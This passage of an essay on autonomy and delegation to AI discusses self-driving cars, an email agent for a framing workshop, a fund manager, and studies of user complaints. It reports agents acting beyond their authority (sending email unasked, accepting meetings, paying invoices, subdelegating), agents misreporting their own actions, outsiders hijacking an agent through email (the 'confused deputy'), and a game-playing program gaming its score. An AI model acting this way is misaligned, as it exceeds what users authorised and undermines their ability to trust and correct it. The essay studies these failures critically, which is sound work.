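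According to Kirby, the condition is mainly meant to recognise that our own autonomy is often an important reason for action. Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world". They partly settle what is valuable for them by choosing projects, commitments and relationships. Nora had no particular reason to be at a rehearsal on Thursdays until she took up the cello. A perfect predictor of her existing values would leave out the part of choosing in which she creates a reason instead of finding one.

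Other reasons can outweigh the reason to decide for oneself. If the road to the rehearsal is flooded, it may be better for the car to stay put, even though the decision to go was Nora's. So the independence condition allows for degrees of sensitivity.

Kirby distinguishes this value from a stricter principle of autonomy in Raz's early work. Under that principle, reason never justifies giving up one's right and duty to act on one's own judgment, all things considered. Raz thinks the principle still allows deference, because a person who follows an authority, takes advice or relies on a technical device does so on her own judgment that this is the better way to act. On this view, Nora exercises her autonomy when she decides that the car drives better than she does.

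Raz's theory needs some adjustment before it fits the car. He wrote about commands, whereas a car mostly acts without giving any. He also held that consent generally cannot justify an authority that fails his conditions. But in the working test, a valid delegation can make it acceptable for someone else to control even a highly sensitive object. Nora may let her sister plan all of Sunday, for example, including time with friends. The independence condition is therefore more useful here for explaining what makes an object sensitive than for forbidding its delegation.

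It also has trouble with trivial choices, such as whether to salt one's dinner, because a person hardly creates their moral world by making them. A person's claim to make these choices seems to rest on sovereignty instead.

### The keen driver

Tom has spent twenty years learning to drive well. He gets up early to have the mountain roads to himself, and on a track he lets the rear wheels slide on purpose. Wheel slip is a technical matter for Nora, but Tom sees controlling it as one of the best things he does, and he cares about steering the way other people care about a career. In driving, he has a good deal of what *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) calls domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a defined realm of skill or expertise.

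One view is that sensitivity depends on the person. The same object is sensitive for Tom but not for Nora because their commitments differ. This view fits the idea that autonomy means living by one's own values, and Raz's point that people partly define what is valuable for them. It also explains why the same software could be convenient in Nora's car and intrusive in Tom's.

But suppose Nora's aunt grew up in a household where the men decided where everyone went. She has never chosen a destination and says she doesn't mind. If sensitivity depends only on what a person cares about, her husband takes nothing from her when he decides where she may go. People with the least practice in running their own lives would then have the weakest claim to do so.

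The rival view is that sensitivity depends on the kind of matter. On this view, where to live, whom to love and what to believe are sensitive matters for everybody, and wheel slip isn't sensitive for anybody. This protects the aunt, and it is practical because an engineer who designs a braking system for a million drivers can't interview them all. But it also implies that one of the main things in Tom's life is a technical detail.

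Raz's realism about reasons suggests a way to combine the two. He thinks that whether a person has a reason to do something is in general a fact, whether or not she believes it. So the aunt may have good reason to choose where she goes even though she has never thought so. But facts about reasons can include facts about a person's projects, and Tom's project is real because he has built years of his life around it, not just insisted on it in an argument.

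On this combined view, the kind of object sets a presumption about whether it is sensitive. A person's deep commitments can make a usually insensitive object sensitive for her, but mere indifference doesn't easily do the reverse. Someone who doesn't care where she goes can still delegate the choice, but somebody has to at least ask her.

Tom's commitment does not give him a claim over everything that happens on the road. A skid on a public street endangers cyclists, and his love of sliding is no reason for them to bear the risk. A law requiring stability control there may be justified even if it reduces his autonomy somewhat, though it would be much harder to justify on an empty track.

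### Braking without being asked

Tom's ordinary car can already take over from him. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not reacted. Intelligent speed assistance uses cameras or map data to determine the speed limit and responds when the driver exceeds it. The EU's General Safety Regulation, adopted in 2019, has required both in all newly registered cars since July 2024.

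The regulation leaves the driver in charge with both emergency braking and speed assistance. He must be able to override the emergency brake, and he can switch it off through a sequence of actions, though it comes back on the next time he starts the car. Speed assistance must not prevent him from exceeding the limit it indicates. Depending on the manufacturer, it may sound a warning, vibrate, push back against his foot or gently reduce the car's speed. He can override it by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the next start.

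Only the emergency brake takes over without a request. Speed assistance is closer to advice, since the driver still chooses his speed. Neither system depends on a valid delegation from the driver. He may have ticked a box when he bought the car, but legislators required both systems in new cars, so he could not have bought a new one without them.

This hardly matters for emergency braking if the object is insensitive. When Tom fails to see a child step out, the car brakes a second before he would have. The override is for cases when the sensors are wrong, such as when the car brakes for a plastic bag with a lorry close behind. It also lets Tom keep the final say, which does little harm as long as drivers seldom misuse it.

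Speed is more contentious. A limiter with no override would remove the driver's freedom to speed, and also his judgment when an ambulance needs to get past or a camera misreads a sign. Someone could argue that driving above the limit was never his own affair, so the limiter would take nothing that belongs to him. Charles Taylor's red light is a similar case, but it leaves the driver physically able to drive on to let the ambulance past.

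*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* calls for people to supervise AI applications whenever they are running and to be able to switch off individual functions or the whole application. This makes good sense for speed assistance. It seems excessive for wheel-slip control, because drivers can't supervise corrections they can't notice, and most would only make the car more dangerous by turning them off.

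Raz's defence of relying on devices doesn't cover control that a person knows nothing about. If Nora has never heard of slip control, she can't have judged that it deserves her trust. In *The Problem of Authority*, as Kirby quotes it, Raz even says that an authority can exist only if people can know about it, although Kirby argues that other parts of Raz's work point the other way. The case for unnoticed control therefore has to rest on its object being insensitive, and a manufacturer who keeps a function secret needs to be right about that.

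### Why people resist help they did not ask for

Researchers may not be able to identify sensitive objects just by asking people when they feel a loss of autonomy, because that feeling may not coincide with a machine taking over a sensitive object. In a field study reported in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 305 participants about 23 everyday scenarios in which an AI-based assistant showed different levels of initiative, to see whether people recognise when such assistants overstep. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism, meaning help that steers people for their own good without taking the choice away. They consistently resisted fully autonomous actions, but did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy.

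A companion study by the same author, *From Whether to How Much* (2025), had a similar result. Its 272 participants also considered 23 everyday scenarios, and they most often chose to delegate part of the task.

Unrequested help can be insulting, which may be why people resist something that they don't think reduces their autonomy. In the two studies in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), unrequested help made people feel a greater threat to their self-image and less inclined to adopt the AI. A driver whose car corrects his parking may keep full control but still resent the implication that he can't park.

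Distrust is another reason to keep control. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, each additional point of trust in the AI was associated with about half a point more willingness to automate, a much larger association than the one for worries about fulfilment. Someone who expects the assistant to book the wrong train has reason to stop it even if the booking isn't sensitive. Who starts the handover may also matter. *Assistant or Actor?* cites work by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control when they initiated a delegation themselves, while delegation initiated by the system could provoke reactance, the urge to resist a perceived restriction.

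People can also fail to notice a real loss. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* raises the concern that AI may be so opaque that people don't notice its restrictions and so feel no reactance. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which only 62.7% of participants whose agent had full access to their personal information recognised that its replies contained details they had marked as sensitive. Participants also felt more in control with an agent that handed decisions back only when it detected a privacy risk than with an agent that had no autonomy, although they had less direct oversight of the first agent.

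So people's resistance or calm acceptance is weak evidence of whether an object is sensitive. Both reactions are still useful to a designer, who has good reason to avoid insulting people even when their autonomy isn't at risk.

### Ten years of small detours

One objection to the working test is that it applies to one object at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of many small choices. Suppose Nora's car picks her route every morning for ten years. On any given day the routes differ by a minute or two, she doesn't mind which one the car takes, and no single trip deprives her of anything that matters. Over the years, though, these choices affect which streets she knows, which shops she uses and whether she ever passes the swimming pool she keeps meaning to join. If the software has kept her out of half the city, she might reasonably say that this was hers to decide.

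A defender of the test can answer that the pattern is a separate object of control. Each morning's route is insensitive, but which parts of the city Nora gets to know is sensitive, and she never delegated that. This answer gives the right verdict but raises two problems. First, perhaps nobody ever made a decision about the pattern, and somebody has to notice it before the test can apply. Second, almost any trivial choice belongs to some larger pattern that matters, so without a limit on which patterns count, almost nothing would remain insensitive.

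Wheel slip suggests where the limit might lie. The computer could correct Nora's wheels a million times without making a decision about her life, because each correction serves an aim she already has and leaves no question of value open. Each choice of route involves a small question of value, such as whether she prefers the river or the ring road, or familiar streets or new ones, and many of these choices together can amount to a decision about her life.

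The car could therefore show Nora a map of her year's journeys and ask whether she wants to continue the same way. One question a year would burden her much less than one at every junction, and it would let her decide on the overall pattern of her journeys. But after ten years she may have no interest in the other half of the city because she has never seen it, and then the car's routes will have shaped her answer as much as her own values have.

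## Authority and scope when an AI agent runs an inbox

A self-driving car can only take people places, so even a vague instruction to it has fairly narrow limits. An AI agent with access to an email account can do almost anything a person does by writing to others, such as making promises, spending money or falling out with a relative. Ruth runs a picture-framing workshop and gets ninety messages a day. She connects an agent to her account, types "Handle my email" and goes back to work. She is competent, nobody has pressured her, and the inbox is hers. Whether she has validly delegated anything therefore depends on whether she had adequate information and set a definite scope, and her instruction does little to establish either.

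### From sorting to paying

The agent starts by sorting newsletters into one folder and customers' questions into another. Any reading of "handle" covers this, and Ruth can easily move a message back. It is less clear that she authorised the agent to delete newsletters permanently.

The agent then tells a customer who asked whether the workshop opens on Saturdays. It also assures another customer that a frame will be ready for his wedding, which makes a promise in Ruth's name rather than just passing on a fact. Ruth's sister writes to ask whether Ruth is still angry about Christmas. The instruction literally covers this message too, but the sister wants an answer from Ruth herself, and hardly anyone would think Ruth meant to delegate that.

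Ruth's landlord proposes a meeting on Thursday at ten to discuss the lease. The agent accepts because her calendar is empty and an hour of her time seems a minor commitment. But Ruth has been putting off this conversation on her solicitor's advice, which the agent could not have learned from her email.

An invoice for £640 arrives from a timber supplier, and the agent can pay it with the card details saved in Ruth's browser. Software makers call this kind of access a permission, which can be confusing, because Ruth hasn't decided whether the agent may use the card. The invoice may give the agent a reason to pay, but only Ruth can authorise the payment. Anyone who knows her email address can also put instructions in front of the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses the "confused deputy", a program with valid credentials that outsiders trick into misusing them.

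Finally, the agent passes the invoices and three years of Ruth's correspondence to a second agent, run by a bookkeeping service she has never heard of. Sarah chose John to go to the shops because she knew him, and she might well have objected if he had sent his cousin. Authority to do a job doesn't automatically include authority to choose somebody else to do it, though it may cover routine help, such as using a courier.

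*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes two rules for such chains. An agent that delegates a subtask should grant only the access the subtask needs, so the bookkeeping agent would get the invoices but not the sister's letters. Each agent should also be accountable for the whole task it accepted, including any part it delegates. These rules limit the damage and make it easier to trace, but they don't settle whether Ruth agreed to a second agent. Information also gets lost in long chains. If the first agent asks the second to clear all outstanding invoices, the second may pay one that Ruth was disputing, because nobody told it about the dispute.

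### Actual authority

Lawyers have dealt with vague instructions to assistants for centuries. The law of agency governs cases where one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, the relationship arises when the principal indicates that the agent is to act for her, the agent consents, and the principal keeps the right to control the agent.

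The agent's actual authority covers what he reasonably believes the principal wants him to do, given what she has said or done. It includes the steps the job normally requires, so she doesn't have to list them. The standard depends neither on her literal words alone nor on wishes she kept to herself. A human assistant whom Ruth told to handle her email could reasonably believe that he may tell customers about Saturdays. On his first day, he could not reasonably believe that he may pay £640 to a new bank account. If he had paid the same supplier every month for a year and Ruth had seen the statements and never objected, he probably could, because her conduct would have widened his authority.

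The law also recognises apparent authority, which protects the people an agent deals with. If Ruth has led the supplier to believe that her assistant may order timber, an order can bind her even if she had privately told the assistant not to place it. This is a sensible way to decide who bears a loss, but it doesn't show that the decision was hers. Whether the assistant respected her autonomy depends on its actual authority.

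Actual authority is close to scope in the working test. Because it is doubtful that a program reasonably believes anything, we can apply the concept to software by asking what a sensible assistant would have concluded from the same instructions. This works for the opening hours but less well for the landlord, since an assistant in the workshop would also have heard Ruth sigh whenever he rang. Under the law, Ruth can give someone actual authority while knowing very little about how that person works, but a valid delegation requires that she have adequate information.

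### An agent with more than one master

A human agent must be loyal to the principal alone, unless the principal agrees otherwise. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that an AI agent can't meet this requirement, because several parties govern its behaviour: the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it, and the user. Developers' instructions override users' for safety and security reasons.

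Some of this doesn't harm Ruth's autonomy. If she tells the agent to assure a customer that a new frame is an antique, it may refuse, because deceiving customers isn't purely her own affair. An agent with undivided loyalty would help her commit fraud. But if suppliers pay the provider a commission and it steers the agent towards them, Ruth's delegation isn't properly informed, just as Sarah's isn't when John secretly profits from the expensive shop. Ruth's position may even be worse than Sarah's, because a provider can change its instructions at any time, so a delegation that was well informed in March may not be in June, even though Ruth has done nothing differently.

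It is also legally unclear who Ruth's agent is. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that an AI system can't be a legal agent because it cannot make agreements, own property or pay damages. It can't be the provider's subagent either, because a subagent is personally liable to the principal and has to put the principal's interests before the provider's. In the paper's example of an AI-run literary agency, the company is therefore the legal agent and takes full responsibility for what its software does. But the paper finds no agency relationship when a coding tool updates a user's blog under the user's own name. An inbox agent that signs its messages "Ruth" seems similar to that coding tool, so she may have less legal protection than the word "agent" suggests.

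### Mateescu's five conditions

Since the law fits so awkwardly, it helps to have conditions written for AI agents in particular. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that reliable and transparent software is not enough, because the relation between user and agent must itself be legitimate. He proposes five conditions, and Ruth's inbox could fail any of them:

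- **Authorization.** Users can determine which activities they delegate, and can change or withdraw that authority. Merely using a product or accepting its general terms doesn't count. The condition fails if connecting the account switches on payments by default.
- **Bounded scope.** Clear limits apply to what the agent may do alone, such as spending caps or situations in which it must seek new authority. The condition fails if the agent begins by answering customers' questions and ends up negotiating discounts with them.
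- **Intelligible oversight.** Users can reconstruct what the agent did, on what authority and why, without having to understand its internal workings. The condition fails if Ruth finds the landlord in her calendar and the log offers only four hundred lines of technical operations.
- **Contestability.** Users can interrupt, revise or refuse what the agent does, since it may follow its instructions and still conflict with their values. The condition fails if Ruth sees the promise about the wedding frame taking shape and has no way to stop it.
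- **Preservation of practical capacities.** Users stay involved enough to supervise and judge. The condition fails if, after some years, Ruth can no longer tell a good reply to a customer from a bad one.

Authorization and bounded scope correspond closely to parts of valid delegation. Intelligible oversight and contestability apply mostly after the agent has started work. They make the power to revoke usable, because Ruth can't withdraw authority over payments she doesn't know about. Preserving capacities is less clearly a condition of validity. Ruth's delegation doesn't become invalid when her skills fade, but she becomes less able to judge whether to continue it.

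The list seems too demanding for small tasks. Sarah can't reconstruct why John picked those particular apples, and an agent that handles newsletters doesn't need an appeals procedure. Mateescu allows for this by letting the evidence required vary from one domain to another. The list may also be too easy to satisfy. He treats Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which books restaurants and buys tickets in the background, as an example of authorisation because the user explicitly starts it. But starting an agent is a separate decision from authorising a particular kind of action. Ruth explicitly started her agent too, and it is still unclear whether she authorised the payment.

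Mateescu contrasts such agents with Calendar.help, an earlier email assistant that only arranged meetings. Its users handed over the tedious exchange of possible times, but they heard from it often, could see what it was doing and could easily correct it. He thinks it posed no fundamental threat to their agency, but he worries about "background delegation", in which an agent keeps working across many kinds of task while its user pays only occasional attention.

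### What Ruth does while the agent works

The five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* give a more exact picture of how involved a user is. Applied to Ruth's inbox, they look like this:

| Ruth's role | What the agent does | How she controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests wording or summarises a thread when she wants help | She plans and directs the work herself |
| Collaborator | Drafts some replies while she writes others | She edits its drafts and can take over at any point |
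| Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks about her preferences | She comments, requests changes or pauses it |
| Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | She supplies a password, or accepts or rejects a proposal |
| Observer | Handles everything | She can read a log and use an emergency switch |

The paper treats the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent could still be built to ask Ruth about every message.

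Ruth's role describes how involved she is, which is different from how much authority she exercises. As an observer, she might have written two careful pages about what the agent may do, in which case everything it does within those limits is authorised. As a collaborator, she might approve drafts she hasn't read. She could also take different roles for different tasks, such as observer for sorting, consultant for difficult replies and approver for payments.

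The observer's role is weak if the only control is a switch that stops everything, because Ruth can't withdraw authority over payments without also giving up the sorting. She formally keeps the power to revoke, but she may put up with payments she no longer wants in order to keep the sorting.

An approver can set the agent's scope by specifying in advance which actions need her approval. Otherwise the agent has to judge which actions are consequential, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves how to do this as an open problem. Accepting a meeting, for example, looks trivial to an agent that doesn't know a solicitor is involved.

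### What users object to

*Assistant or Actor?* reports an experiment in which twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated each one on scales from 1 to 5. In one task, the agent drafted an email to a professor and sent it without showing it to the student first. This task received the lowest rating for trust, 3.10, and the highest for wanting the agent to ask before acting, 4.65. For a task with higher stakes, finding the right version of a final assignment to submit, trust was 3.80 and the desire to be asked first was 2.40. The students could check the chosen file before using it, but they could not take back the email.

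All twenty students picked out the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without asking. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

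Perhaps that student authorised the sending and afterwards wished for a safer design. Or perhaps "send it" meant "send it when I've seen it", as it often would between a manager and a new assistant. We can't tell which from the study, because it measured trust and preferences, not what the students thought they had authorised. People can also regret a valid delegation. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways, including that another person would read it. Still, the results suggest that high stakes alone don't explain when people want an agent to ask.

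*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers a wider range of complaints. The team collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, many of them devoted to coding. They used a language model to find 6,623 reported instances of agents departing from users' expectations, in 4,367 posts, and sorted them into 23 categories. Of these instances, 7.5% involved an agent acting outside its task, 4.2% taking a consequential step without asking, 1.2% asking unnecessarily, and 0.6% creating needless subagents or giving them too much access.

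These percentages don't show how often each failure happens, since people choose what to post about. When the researchers presented 73 experienced users with short scenarios, the number who had experienced each kind of failure was unrelated to how common it was on Reddit. Participants also rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61. They rated failing to ask and unauthorised subdelegation as both serious and hard to notice. If those ratings are right, complaints will tend to leave out some of the worst breaches of authority. But only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and many were judging failures they had never experienced.

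The study defines a failure by what users expect, which can differ from what they have authorized. Ruth might expect the agent to leave the landlord alone without having limited its power to accept meetings. This mismatch is good evidence that she didn't know how the agent would behave, so her delegation may have been poorly informed. It is weaker evidence that the agent exceeded its scope.

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how users set those limits. With a language model's help, they coded 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw for the value at stake, the part of the system involved, and whether the user's experience had supported that value. Concerns about cost, access, review and installation had more to do with conditions users had set for the agent than with the quality of its answers. Among posts that mainly described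 how well the agent did a task, 67.7% reported that the value at stake was met, compared with 29.4% of posts that mainly described the work of supervising it.

One user in this study was afraid to connect the agent to company data, while another was arranging to give theirs a phone number and a debit card. Both were deliberately deciding the agent's scope. But people who never noticed a default setting would not have posted about it, so posts can't show how many users understand what they have allowed. The figures also count posts rather than people, and a few prolific writers may have written many of them.

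### Approving everything or approving once

Ruth's obvious remedy is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts. On Tuesday it asks her sixty times. She reads the first ten requests carefully, but by the afternoon she is pressing "yes" while holding a frame together with her other hand. One of the day's requests is to pay the disputed invoice. It appears on her screen and she approves it, but this is hardly an informed decision. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that providers can use approvals to present a harmful outcome as the user's own choice. Ruth could then take more of the blame while gaining little control.

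She could instead approve everything once, when she connects the account. The screen lists the agent's powers to read, write, send and delete email, and to make purchases. She reads the list carefully but can't picture what she is agreeing to, because "send email" covers both sending the opening hours and replying to her sister. She therefore grants authority she doesn't understand, and a single approval doesn't secure what adequate information was supposed to secure. Approval at every step doesn't either, because she gives it without attention.

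Part of this dilemma comes from treating all oversight as a series of questions. Ma and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms. A gate is a limit that the user sets once and that holds without her watching. A record lets her check afterwards what the agent did. A request needs her answer while the agent is working. Users in their study objected mainly to requests, especially about steps they had already authorised. One complained that his computer kept asking permission for things he had told the agent to do, and took this to mean he had set it up wrongly. Another was content with a single gate on outgoing messages: "nothing sends without a human".

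Gates suit Ruth well because she can express them in terms of her own life instead of the software's functions. "Never write to my family" and "never pay anyone I haven't paid before" are easy to understand and remember. Together they would have protected the sister's letter and stopped the payment to a new account. They would not have stopped the meeting with the landlord, because Ruth didn't foresee it. An accurate record would at least have let her find out on Monday evening and cancel. In 10.3% of the instances that Mittal and colleagues found, the agent misreported its own actions, so the record should come from the email system, not the agent's summary.

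Requests still have a place, but many requests that each seem minor can together damage a person's attention, as sixty in a day did to Ruth's. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated unnecessary asking among the least serious failures, at 1.93 out of 5. But they were judging one scenario, so the rating doesn't measure the effect of repeated requests.

### Pausing when the risk is high

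A natural compromise is for the agent to work alone until it detects a risk. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* tested a version of this with 450 people in the United States. They provided real information about themselves, including things they didn't want others to know, and an agent then spoke for them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. The agent asked some participants to approve every message, sent everything on its own for others, and for the rest paused only when a separate model detected possibly sensitive information. The researchers also varied how much of this personal information the agent could use.

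Besides feeling more in control, people whose agent paused at risks worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more than those who approved every message. Of those whose agent paused at risks, 68% correctly identified whether it had leaked sensitive information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. With at most 150 people in each group, the six-point gap could easily be due to chance.

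The researchers suggest that constant approval tires people out, which is plausible, but they didn't measure fatigue, and a study of about fifteen minutes is too short to show what happens after weeks of approving actions. We also learn little about validity from the experiment, because participants had to confirm before the chat that they understood what the agent could do, so they were better informed than Ruth was on Monday. People can also feel in control when they have authorised something they don't understand.

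The detector raised three false alarms across 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 disclosures, about a sixth of those that human annotators found. If an agent pauses only when it detects a risk, it will send the messages with missed disclosures without anyone reviewing them, and the user may take the lack of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. A user who reviews every message might catch these disclosures, even when tired.

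Risk is also different from lack of authority. If Ruth has forbidden the agent to buy anything, a £5 purchase is low-risk but unauthorised. Her monthly rent is a large payment, but she may have authorised it years ago. A detector that checks only for risk would allow the purchase and interrupt the rent. Pausing the agent when an action looks risky therefore works best within limits that Ruth has already set, and she needs to know roughly what the provider counts as a risk. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly recommends standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. For critical tasks, it recommends access that lasts only as long as the task and, where appropriate, requires a person's approval.

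Ruth still has to set limits before she knows what they mean in practice. She could start with narrow ones and widen them as she learns. For the first month, the agent might sort messages and draft replies but send nothing. It could then show her the thirty replies about opening hours that she sent unchanged, and ask whether it may send such replies itself. With those examples in front of her, she would understand what she was approving much better than if the agent had only asked for permission to "send email". New human assistants usually gain authority this way. It still takes some attention, but spending half an hour a month is easier than making sixty careful decisions a day.

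### Whether such assistants are feasible at all

Researchers at Google DeepMind had asked what kind of AI assistants we want to see in the world. In *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf*, Milano and Nyholm (2024) respond that we should first ask whether such assistants are feasible, given basic ethical and legal requirements. The two key issues they identify are who is liable and whether users can effectively transfer some of their powers as agents to an AI assistant.

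The worry about transferring powers is that Ruth may not have transferred any to the software. When a human assistant promises a customer that a frame will be ready, he understands that he is committing Ruth, and he can answer to her for it. Software can't take on an obligation or answer for anything. On this view, Ruth has only set a process going, and the promise to the bridegroom is text that nobody decided to send.

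The best answer is that Ruth can keep her power to make promises, rather than transfer it, and use it in advance by deciding that certain messages will count as hers. A vending machine can't understand contracts, but it can sell a drink on its owner's behalf because the owner has decided what it sells and at what price. Similarly, Ruth can decide that any reply commits her if it states her opening hours or promises a frame in three weeks or more.

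This answer works only where she has settled the terms. It easily covers the opening hours, and it covers the wedding frame if she has set a minimum time. It doesn't cover an agent that decides for itself what to promise and to whom. Milano and Nyholm's doubt is therefore a serious objection to "Handle my email", but much less so to a delegation with definite limits.

Liability is harder to resolve. If the frame is late, the bridegroom will complain to Ruth, Ruth may complain to the company that sold her the agent, and that company may blame the one that trained the model. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts concluded that existing legal duties apply to particular roles and sectors and don't fit neatly with an agent built from many suppliers' parts. However, the revised EU Product Liability Directive makes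 clear that software, including AI, can count as a product subject to no-fault liability. Legislators could also make the provider answer for the agent's conduct as if it were the provider's own, as *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests for the literary agency.

The same paper explains why this may not help Ruth much now. Providers can use their terms of service to cap their liability or keep disputes out of court. Lawyers and financial advisers have duties that a contract can't remove, but most fields where AI agents work, including email management, have no such rules. Legislation could largely solve the liability problem, so it is more an argument for better law than proof that assistants are infeasible.

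Compensation would not restore Ruth's autonomy, because even if the provider refunds the £640, the payment still wasn't her decision. To prevent another such payment, somebody must be able to step in. Jenkins and colleagues say effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Ruth has the authority because it is her inbox, but the knowledge may be in logs that another company controls, and the agent may finish before she could react. Providers can change both. Nyholm has since treated the question as partly one of design in work with Kuilman and colleagues (2025), *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, whose subtitle refers to ethical design requirements for such agents.

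## Goals and core values when a fund manager invests

Ruth never made clear what her agent could do with her inbox. A delegation can make the agent's powers clear and still go wrong. Clara, a retired teacher, signs a contract that lets Martin, a fund manager, invest her savings of £200,000 as he thinks best. She compared several managers before choosing him, she knows his fees and his record, and she can dismiss him at a month's notice. Her only instruction is "Maximise my returns." Clara is a committed pacifist who once turned down a well-paid job because the company made parts for missiles. Martin buys the fund with the best prospects this year, which holds shares in several arms makers.

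Nobody pressured or deceived Clara, and she hired Martin to choose funds. If he has failed to respect her autonomy, it is because his control lacks accord, the fit between a delegate's control and the delegator's goals and core values.

### What accord requires

Returns are a goal for Clara, and pacifism is a core value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) says roughly that values are what people really care about, while goals are often strategies for pursuing them, and preferences depend on how people currently understand their options. Clara wants returns to help pay for her granddaughter's studies and to avoid depending on her children. If she inherited a fortune, she would stop caring about returns. She holds her pacifism for its own sake and judges jobs, politicians and investments by it.

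Martin's control is in accord with Clara's goals and core values if it competently serves the goals she hired him for and stays within her core values. One bad year doesn't break accord, because competent managers have bad years. When a goal conflicts with a core value, the value takes precedence unless Clara decides otherwise, and Martin can't make that decision for her. If her granddaughter needed an expensive operation, Clara could tell Martin to buy the arms fund, and she would not be setting aside her pacifism lightly.

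*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. Clara might agree that the arms fund is excellent as a fund, with high returns and low costs, and still not want to own it. Martin mistook a judgment about funds for a judgment about what Clara wants.

Accord doesn't depend on what Martin knew. If Clara never mentioned her pacifism, he may not be to blame, but her shares in missile makers still conflict with it. Accord also doesn't require delegation, since relatives can decide by an unconscious patient's values.

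### Six things the manager might follow

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things an AI system could follow when it acts for someone: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A human manager faces the same choice, and it affects what Martin does with the arms fund.

If Martin follows Clara's instruction literally, he buys the fund. He probably also does worse, putting all her savings into whatever has the highest expected return, however risky, and perhaps borrowing more to invest. Gabriel mentions King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and a program trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. The program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

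Clara obviously intended Martin to seek good returns at a risk a retired teacher can bear. It is less obvious whether she intended to exclude arms makers, because she wasn't thinking about them. Gabriel notes that understanding a person's intention may require knowing her preferences and values. He also cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to partial plans that people fill in later. Clara's plan leaves open whether to invest in arms makers, and if Martin knows she is a pacifist, he should ask her before deciding.

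He could instead infer her preferences from her behaviour (her revealed preferences). Suppose Clara has owned an ordinary index fund for eleven years, with about 2% of it in arms makers. Martin might infer that she doesn't mind. But perhaps she never read the list of holdings, or thought 2% was too little to worry about. In general, many sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour, and to choose between them an observer has to make assumptions about how rational the person is. Behaviour is also a poor guide to situations that rarely arise, and people often make choices that harm them. If Clara has sold her shares in every crash, a manager who copies her will also sell when prices are low.

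According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), many AI developers nevertheless tend to give users what their choices or clicks suggest they want, although a consensus is emerging that this is not enough. Preferences can be underspecified, misinformed or harmful. They can also be adaptive, meaning that people with few opportunities learn to want less.

Informed preferences are those Clara would have if she were rational and knew the facts. She would refuse the fund if she knew what it held, so this guide seems to give the right answer. But Martin may think an informed Clara would keep her shares because she would know that selling them won't prevent any war. That reasoning misses her objection if she avoids arms shares because she doesn't want to profit from weapons, whatever the effect on the industry. Gabriel points out that on David Hume's view, a rational and informed person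 can have any ends, so being rational and informed would not change Clara's pacifism. Other philosophers think that ends themselves can be irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. A manager who held such a view and thought pacifism foolish could conclude that a rational Clara would give it up.

Martin could also do what is objectively in Clara's interest. More money would make her old age more secure, so he might buy the arms fund for her own good. According to Gabriel, the most widespread accounts of well-being include autonomy, so Martin would have to consider it. But he, not Clara, would decide how to weigh it against security.

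Finally, an agent that follows values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". The choice between the two matters here, because Martin should avoid the fund by Clara's values but may be free to buy it by her society's, since arms companies are legal and many of her neighbours think they are needed for defence. Gabriel mainly seeks principles that people who disagree about morality could all accept for a powerful technology. Accord is narrower and depends only on the delegator's own values, though other people's claims may still limit what Martin should do for Clara.

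Gabriel considers it an advantage that values can combine a person's direction with fixed constraints. This suits Clara, who can let Martin seek the highest returns provided that he leaves out arms makers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for anyone to put them into practice. The objection is fair for an engineer who has to build a system for everybody, but Clara can easily list the industries she wants to exclude.

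Someone who cares only about sovereignty might reply, as with the lamb in the restaurant, that Clara chose to let Martin decide. This would be convincing if she had considered arms makers and left the matter to him, but she never did.

### Current wishes and idealised ones

Suppose Clara replaces Martin with an AI agent. Its designers must decide whether it should copy her current preferences exactly or act on an idealised version of them, meaning what she would want with more time and knowledge. Kuilman and colleagues argue that each option has a drawback.

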